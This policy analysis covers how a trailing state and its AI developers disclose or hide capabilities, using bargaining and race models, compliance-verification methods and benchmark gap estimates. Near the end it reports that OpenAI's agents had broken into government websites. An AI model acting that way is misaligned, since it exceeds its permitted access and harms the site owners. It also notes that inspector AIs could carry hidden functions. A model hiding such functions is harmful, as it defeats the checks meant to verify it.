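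Suppose the trailing state would win a war either 50 or 20 percent of the time, with equal odds, and does not know which. War is then worth 15 dollars to it on average, so a leader that thinks the trailing state is ignorant offers 15. Learning its strength is worth the most to the trailing state when it faces this offer. If it found it was strong, it would refuse and expect 30 dollars from war, so learning is worth 7.50 on average. A leader that expects the trailing state to know its strength offers 30, which even a strong state would accept, but then the trailing state has no reason to pay to learn. If learning costs less than 7.50, both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. The trailing state learns its strength 55 percent of the time, and the leader makes the low offer more often as learning becomes more expensive.

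| Cost of learning one's own strength | Chance that the leader makes the low offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dollars | 40 percent | 11 percent |
| 6 dollars | 80 percent | 22 percent |
| More than 7.50 dollars | 100 percent | 0 |

A request for test results could therefore inform the trailing state as well as the leader. It may lead a government to run tests it would otherwise have skipped, and some governments will find they are stronger than they thought. If tests are cheap and both sides see the results, this discovery does no harm in the example, because the leader then knows what to offer. The danger arises when tests are expensive enough that the leader cannot tell whether its rival has run them.

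### Companies that know more than their governments

Private companies hold much of the relevant information about AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that a handful of companies hold the technical expertise in advanced AI. The US government relies on voluntary information-sharing agreements, which CNAS expects to become less adequate as the companies have more to lose from transparency. If the leading state's government struggles to learn what its developers have, a trailing state's government may also struggle to learn what it is being asked to disclose.

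*War as an Internal Information Problem*, an early draft by the political scientist Jason Davis (2021), shows how an intelligence agency's misreporting to its own leader could be enough to cause a war. In the model, the agency knows its country's strength and reports it to the leader, who then makes a demand. The agency is keener on war than the leader. It reports truthfully when the country is very weak, because it does not want to lose, but it reports medium strength as high strength.

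Suppose a developer takes the agency's place and stands to gain funding from an impressive report. The trailing state makes the final demand, and the leading state knows exactly how strong the trailing state is. A trailing state of the strongest type can safely demand 70 dollars, and one of the middle type 55. The developer gives the same report in both cases, and the government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its state is the strongest type. Demanding 70 yields 59 dollars on average, against 55 for the safe demand. The government therefore demands 70, which leads to war one time in five. Proof given to the leading state would not prevent this, since it already knows the truth and the trailing state's own government does not. Davis's assumption that the rival is better informed than the state's own government is extreme, and he makes it only to isolate the effect.

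A leader may also mistake a company's claims for the state's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions after AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, achieved superhuman play at the board game Go. DeepMind is based in Britain and has an American owner, and the analysts treated its abilities as an extension of American power. A company that boasts to attract investors may therefore change a foreign government's estimates even if its own government never asked it to.

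### From AI capability to bargaining power

In the examples, proof of a better model directly raises the chance of winning a war, but for AI this link is uncertain. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects specialists' essays on whether artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that matches people across most mental work) would transform the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more actors. Patell and Guest doubt that even a large lead would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way on everything. The state would also have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level, which depends on many demanding technical conditions.

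If AI matters only a fifth as much to the outcome of a war, the three settlements move closer together, to 38, 35 and 32 dollars. The loss from showing scores also shrinks, from 5 points to 1. The strongest type still gains by disclosing, but only 2 dollars instead of 10. Commercial losses do not shrink. If publishing the scores would also cost its companies 3 dollars' worth of business, the strongest type would now keep them secret, though it would have published them before. A state's disclosures therefore depend more on ordinary business motives when the link between AI and military strength is weaker.

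*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists business reasons why a firm in a research race might reveal a success that also helps its rival, including discouraging risk-averse competitors and preventing others from patenting the same idea. A trailing developer that publishes its methods may have such reasons, so a leader cannot assume that the developer's government thinks the methods are militarily harmless.

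A leading state may also respond to what it learns with measures short of war, such as restricting chip exports or sabotaging a rival's data centres. In the earlier example of preventive war, a strike left the leader with 65 dollars, and it struck only if it put the chance of a secret project above 50 percent. If export controls would stop the project just as surely and leave the leader with 77 dollars, it would impose them whenever it put that chance above 10 percent. In equilibrium, only one trailing state in ten would then have a project, so nine in ten of the controls would hit a state that had none. A rising state has a stronger motive to understate its progress when the leader loses less by applying pressure.

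Export controls that the leader would keep regardless of what it learns have the opposite effect, because the trailing state has less to lose by showing its strength. The United States already controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). A developer subject to these controls might even want to show that they have failed, to argue for lifting them.

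### Races in which information changes speed and safety

Bargaining models treat a state's strength as something that already exists. In a race to build a dangerous technology, information about a rival also affects how fast each side goes and how much care it takes. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models such a race between two states. Each has some research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which may cause a disaster that destroys the benefits for both states. If there is no disaster, the loser still gets a share of the benefits, which is smaller the more hostile the two states are.

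Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing safely is worth 10. A state must give up one unit of capability to make the technology completely safe, and the better performer always wins the race. The leader has a capability of 1.0. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from their formulas.

| Trailing state's capability | Both capabilities public | Each state knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
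| 0.9 | 89 percent | 47 percent |
| 0.5 | 44 percent | 47 percent |
| 0.1 | 0 | 47 percent |

If the leader can see that its rival is close behind, it gives up most of its safety to stay ahead, and if it can see that the rival is far behind, it can be careful. If it can't see the rival's capability, it chooses a level of safety in between. Whether public or private information is safer on average depends on how widely capabilities vary. If each state's capability could be anything from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster averages 38 percent with public information and 30 percent with private information. If the range is 0 to 1, the averages are 63 percent and 65 percent, respectively.

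Public information about capabilities becomes safer as luck plays a larger part in the race, because cutting corners on safety then gives less of an advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is riskier than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the outcome. They also find that states take the least risk when they don't know even their own capability.

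These results partly reverse the incentives in the bargaining models. When the trailing state's capability is 0.1, it gets 10 if the leader knows this and about 5 if the leader doesn't, so it gains by showing its weakness. When its capability is 0.9, it gets about 1 if the leader knows and 5 otherwise, so it gains by hiding its strength. But weakness is harder to prove than strength, because a state can show that it has a good model but can hardly show that it has no better one.

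Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the space race, in which the Soviet launch of Sputnik revealed a close competitor and the United States sped up its own programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that the United States might have built up its missiles more slowly if Khrushchev had backed up his boasts. This example is less convincing, because he had only about four launchers in service, too few to back up the boasts, and the United States had sped up in response to Sputnik, which was a real demonstration.

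The trailing state's behavior also depends on how hostile it is. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes cooperation on safety research harder.

Information can also make mutual restraint possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can either keep pace with progress in safety or race ahead of it, risking a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as it sees its rival doing so, and races forever once it sees a violation. But it sees its rival's internal systems only when the rival releases them. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a cheating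 firm can build before its rival reacts.

When disaster risk is very high, firms restrain themselves however long the delay, and when it is very low, no amount of transparency is enough to restrain them. In between, restraint holds only if the delay is short enough. With the profit and discount values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, and a disaster risk that is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, their formula gives a maximum delay of roughly the time a racing firm needs to double its profits while its rival stands still. If the risk is a quarter lower, the maximum falls to the time in which profits grow by about a fifth. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies a similar danger, in which disaster is likely enough that each firm would stop if its rival did. Poor monitoring then turns the race into a war of attrition, with each firm waiting for the other to stop first.

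Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, a trailing state that wants mutual restraint has a reason to reveal its internal systems promptly. This reason is absent from the bargaining models, because in them whatever one side gains by disclosing, the other side loses.

### The case that commitment matters more

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, as the leader, could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A trailing state that fears such a threat may take preventive action against the leader. Knowing more about the leader's present strength would not reassure it, because it fears what the leader will do later.

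Suppose two states divide 100 dollars every year, and the trailing state currently gets 35. Both know that in a year the leader will have an AI system that lets it take everything. The trailing state can prevent this through sabotage, which costs 20 dollars and preserves its share, leaving it with 155 dollars over five years. The leader can offer at most this year's entire 100 dollars to stop the sabotage, because the trailing state can't rely on promises about later years. They therefore fail to agree, even though neither side is hiding anything.

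Patell and Guest explain why promises of restraint are hard to believe in this situation. A government that meant to exploit its advantage would gain so much that it would willingly make ordinary sacrifices first to look trustworthy. A government's intentions could also change, because new people may take office and power may change the people already there. A signal of this year's government's intentions is therefore weak evidence of the next one's.

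Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to one, and whether it would use it. In the five-year example, if the trailing state keeps its 35 dollars whenever the leader's system fails or the leader shows restraint, sabotage is worthwhile only if the trailing state puts its chance of losing everything above one in seven. A modest assurance could bring its estimate below that level, and an alarming disclosure by the leader could push it above.

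This argument limits what the disclosure predictions can explain but does not replace them. The predictions concern the terms a trailing state gets today, while the commitment problem concerns whether those terms will last. Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive conflict over AI is. If it is unlikely, trailing states will mostly be protecting their share of ordinary bargains over chips, trade and influence, and the information models fit that situation better. If it is likely, a trailing state could attack even after accepting every request for disclosure.

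### Verification that reveals little

A trailing state that refuses inspectors because of what else they would see might accept a method that shows only whether it is complying. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, describe six ways to check compliance with rules on training and running large AI models while keeping models, data and code confidential. These methods cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

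| Method | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Record what the chips have done, for confidential analysis | A rival may have supplied or tampered with the chips |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with what the state declared | Stronger versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Nobody has solved some of the technical problems |
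| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately | Staff may stay loyal or never find out |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Use spies and intercepted messages | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Methods based on people could start fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. They suggest combining several methods, which could raise detection to the level that Coe and Vaynman's model requires. In the earlier example, the leader had to detect at least 18 percent of attempts to cheat. Two independent methods that each caught only 10 percent would together catch 19 percent. If neither method revealed anything useful in a conflict, the trailing state would have no reason to refuse on those grounds.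 The 19 percent figure would be too high if one trick could defeat both methods.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can monitor the data centres without seeing the military sites. It also proposes using AI systems as inspectors that could examine secret material and report only whether the rules have been broken. Such a system would be the discreet third party that Coe and Vaynman wanted. But the leader's developers might be best placed to build it, and a trailing state might reasonably fear that they had hidden something in it. According to the paper, governments will probably depend on simpler methods in the near future.

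Barnett suggests that satellite images and records of power supply and chips could replace some visits to sensitive sites, and that rivals could begin by exchanging the locations of their main data centres and updates on their internal capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a narrower exchange, in which American and Chinese officials would share technical practices on common dangers such as cyberattacks without negotiating limits. This would avoid most of the losses in the models, but neither side would learn how strong the other is.

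Even a narrow method may leak more than its designers intend. Daley points out that a long series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store such reports and analyse them years later with better AI. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, conflict could then become more valuable to the leader after the trailing state has agreed to the deal. Daley wants designers to keep the evidence of compliance technically separate from everything else, and to let the monitored state check what the monitor has collected and kept. He calls this filterability and considers it unproven against a determined government.

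Daley also expects arguments about how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. These numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. Daley recommends that both countries test possible monitoring systems together before they settle on negotiating positions. Scientists who did this for a later nuclear test ban took two decades, which he thinks would be far too slow for AI.

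## What trailing AI developers and their governments have disclosed so far

China is the clearest example of a trailing state in AI. Private companies do much of its leading AI work, and several, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, let anyone download their best models. Other governments can test those models without China's consent, so they can learn much of what they might otherwise have to ask for.

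### Measuring the gap without cooperation

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Most users can reach closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only through servers the developer controls. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to an index that the research organization Epoch AI (2026) compiles from many tests. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so this lag is a rough estimate of the gap between the two countries.

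The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a wider gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. A 200-point gap triples the odds of success, so Opus 4.6 would solve about three in four of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

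*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about equal overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

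| Tester and date | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many skills | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

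The testers disagree on whether the gap is shrinking. Epoch's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while UK AISI's estimate for hacking fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap if testers rent the open models from companies that run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the downloaded weights on its own servers.

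CAISI has an interest in the result. It describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the Trump administration directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But it chose its tests for V4 before it saw the results, and both CAISI and UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks.

Outsiders learn less about a model when they cannot download it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American ones. Because of how the model was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests, so their overall estimate is based on a single set of 41 tasks and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

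These estimates cover only models that developers have released. A company may have a better model in-house, and military systems are not included. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that governments and their suppliers both have reasons to say little about AI in diplomacy and intelligence work, so the most consequential uses are the least visible.

### Weights without test results

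Chinese developers have done almost the opposite of the strongest type in the earlier example, which showed its test scores but kept its weights secret. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights and promoted its coding results, but it reported no test results for the model's hacking ability, safeguards against misuse, or resistance to attackers who try to take it over while it works for someone else.

This silence often did not indicate weakness. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking, though well behind the strongest closed American models. It also resisted takeover attempts better than other open-weight models. It refused most openly malicious requests but never refused testers' requests to develop working attacks on software.

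The silence also hid nothing from Washington, because CAISI measured these skills itself from the published weights within weeks. A state trying to conceal a dangerous capability would not publish the system that has it. Z.ai may have thought that hacking scores would not attract customers, or that they would attract regulators. Domestic rules may matter too. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how China requires developers to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments that the state can audit, so Beijing may have results that the public has never seen.

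These companies may give away their weights because the harm is much smaller than the 20 points assumed in the example. American developers are ahead, so they probably learn little from a Chinese model that performs like one they released months ago, and a company's chatbot is a different system from the one the army uses for targeting.

The companies also gain from publishing. Tran notes that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months and infers that restricted access has market value. Because the developer of the best model can charge for access, a trailing developer gives up less by opening its own model, and it may win users and attention. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described publishing as a matter of culture more than commerce and said it helped attract talented staff.

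American companies have behaved similarly when their models were not the best. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a model that scores nine points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and kept GPT-5 closed. Meta gave away its Llama models for years, but Epoch lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's servers. Alibaba publishes some of its Qwen models and sells access to others. Openness seems to depend at least as much on a model's place in the market as on its developer's country.

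### Claims of parity and complaints about chips

DeepSeek's own test results implied that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI measured a gap four times as long. CAISI reproduced the one DeepSeek score it checked, on a public set of hard science questions, where V4 scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. The two estimates differed because of tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On one of these, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

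DeepSeek reported only its most favourable facts, like Milgrom's salesman. Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private software test.

Investors and customers were the most likely audience for these claims. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by July. A government that fears tighter export controls would prefer its companies to sound weaker.

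Chinese executives have sometimes admitted weakness. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening only days after his company's shares began trading, when he had an obvious reason to sound more confident. But executives who say they lack computing power may also want subsidies from Beijing, or want Washington to allow more chip sales to China.

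Some Americans exaggerate China's strength for commercial reasons. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race. His company wanted permission to sell more chips in China.

The Chinese government has guarded AI researchers more closely than model weights. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information about China's progress and partly because the United States might detain executives and use them as leverage. The first concern fits the bargaining models better than the companies' behaviour does, since researchers know about unfinished projects that no one could learn about from a downloaded model.

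### DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of chip time. It estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour. The company said this figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

Many readers missed that qualification. The following month DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. Commentators treated 5.6 million dollars as the price of catching up with America, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about 1.6 billion dollars. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic and supported export controls, argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the long-running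 fall in training costs.

The two dollar figures measure different things, since one is the rent for a single training run and the other is the price of all the machines. Epoch's estimates suggest that DeepSeek did use far less computing power than its American rivals. Epoch estimates about 4 trillion trillion operations for the May 2025 version of R1 and 66 trillion trillion for GPT-5, though it calls the second figure speculative.

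In September 2025, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in *Nature*. The company reported that R1's additional training had cost only $294,000 on 512 chips, and acknowledged using some older Nvidia A100 chips in early experiments. The United States had banned exports of A100s to China in 2022. According to *Nature*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add details about its training data and the model's safety.

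The low figure led careless readers to overestimate DeepSeek's efficiency and drew attention away from its stock of chips, some of which American officials suspected it had obtained despite export controls. The figure could have been used to argue that the controls were futile, but it also alarmed people who wanted them tightened, and Liang had already complained that the controls hurt his company. A reputation for cheap, clever engineering was very valuable to DeepSeek whatever Washington concluded.

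### Secrecy by the leaders

The leading American developers also withhold information. In 2023 OpenAI declined to reveal GPT-4's size, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety. Tran writes that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed more selectively than their public language suggests, withholding details such as architectures and code. Epoch marks its confidence in the training compute of most closed American models from 2025 as "unknown", but rates its estimates for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot models from the same year as likely or better.

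Withholding weights is therefore poor evidence that a developer is behind. Suppose four in five leading developers withhold the weights of their best model and only one in five trailing developers does. If a developer is equally likely to be in either group, learning that it withholds weights raises the chance that it is a leading developer from 50 to 80 percent. These proportions are invented, but the record does show that leading developers withhold weights more often than trailing ones.

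American developers are more open with their own government. CAISI tested versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers cannot get, with the developers' outer layer of safeguards removed. Washington can therefore examine both countries' best released models closely. Beijing can examine its own developers' models, but for most American models it has to rely on whatever access their owners sell or its spies can get.

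### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached by the time of writing, and says that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration.

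The talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments issued almost identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", to meet again in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the quoted passages, neither government promises to disclose what its systems can do.

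On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A government can explain how it tests AI models without revealing the results, so in the bargaining models a trailing state would lose little from this exchange.

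The incident channel could be more revealing, because reporting an accident also discloses something about the system that caused it. Judging by the incidents known so far, the United States might have to disclose more than China. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, recalls that OpenAI's agents had broken into government websites and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. China may have had accidents unknown outside the country. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides had not yet settled the channel's details.

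At that meeting Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the same regional gathering that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. This is roughly what the models predict, since a trailing state gains more from mutual restraint than a leading state that expects its advantage to last. But Trump also objected to "anything to control or stifle" AI, a position that would make sense for him even if China were not a rival.

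Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Neither side could easily check the other's compliance, so for now the understanding is cheap talk. It may still be useful if both militaries already prefer to keep humans involved.

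China may value the AI dialogue mainly for its effect on other disputes. Washington had tightened its chip restrictions days before the summit, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thought Beijing badly needed to stop further controls. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seems to have seen the Geneva talks largely as a way to stabilize relations, while the Americans treated them as a matter of national security. If that is its aim, China would agree to talk whether or not it had anything to hide.

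### How the record compares with the predictions

The models predict how a state responds to a request, but most disclosures so far came from companies that nobody had asked.

| Prediction | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims follow self-interest, not true strength | Companies claim near-parity at launches, and some executives stress weakness when they discuss chips | Fits, but the audiences include customers and investors |
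| Better-placed states show harmless proof, and silence marks the weak | Z.ai published its good coding scores but no hacking scores, although its model led open-weight ones | Fits only in part |
| States withhold proof that would help the leader | Chinese companies publish weights, while officials restrict researchers' travel | Weights do not fit unless they help the leader little |
| States neither confirm nor deny a dangerous capability | Companies omit hacking results but publish models that others can test | Does not fit for released models |
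| A state understates an unfinished project | Outsiders cannot see unreleased or military systems | Cannot be tested |
| A state refuses inspectors or attaches conditions | Neither government has publicly asked to inspect the other's AI projects | Cannot be tested |
| A state withholds even cheap proof until the leader commits to terms | Companies disclose without any terms, and the governments have not publicly bargained over disclosure | Does not fit for companies, and cannot be tested for states |

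We might still learn something about the state from the companies' behaviour, because Beijing could forbid them to publish. It has let them publish model weights so far, which suggests that it does not think releasing the weights is very damaging. It may also think that the commercial influence of widely used Chinese models outweighs whatever Washington learns from them.

A change of policy would be more informative. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights as they caught up, this would fit the bargaining models, but it would fit commercial motives equally well, since a better AI model is worth more to sell. It would be harder to explain commercially if Beijing ordered companies to withhold only models with strong hacking skills while still letting them publish equally profitable ones. Even then, the government might be worried about criminals at home rather than the United States.
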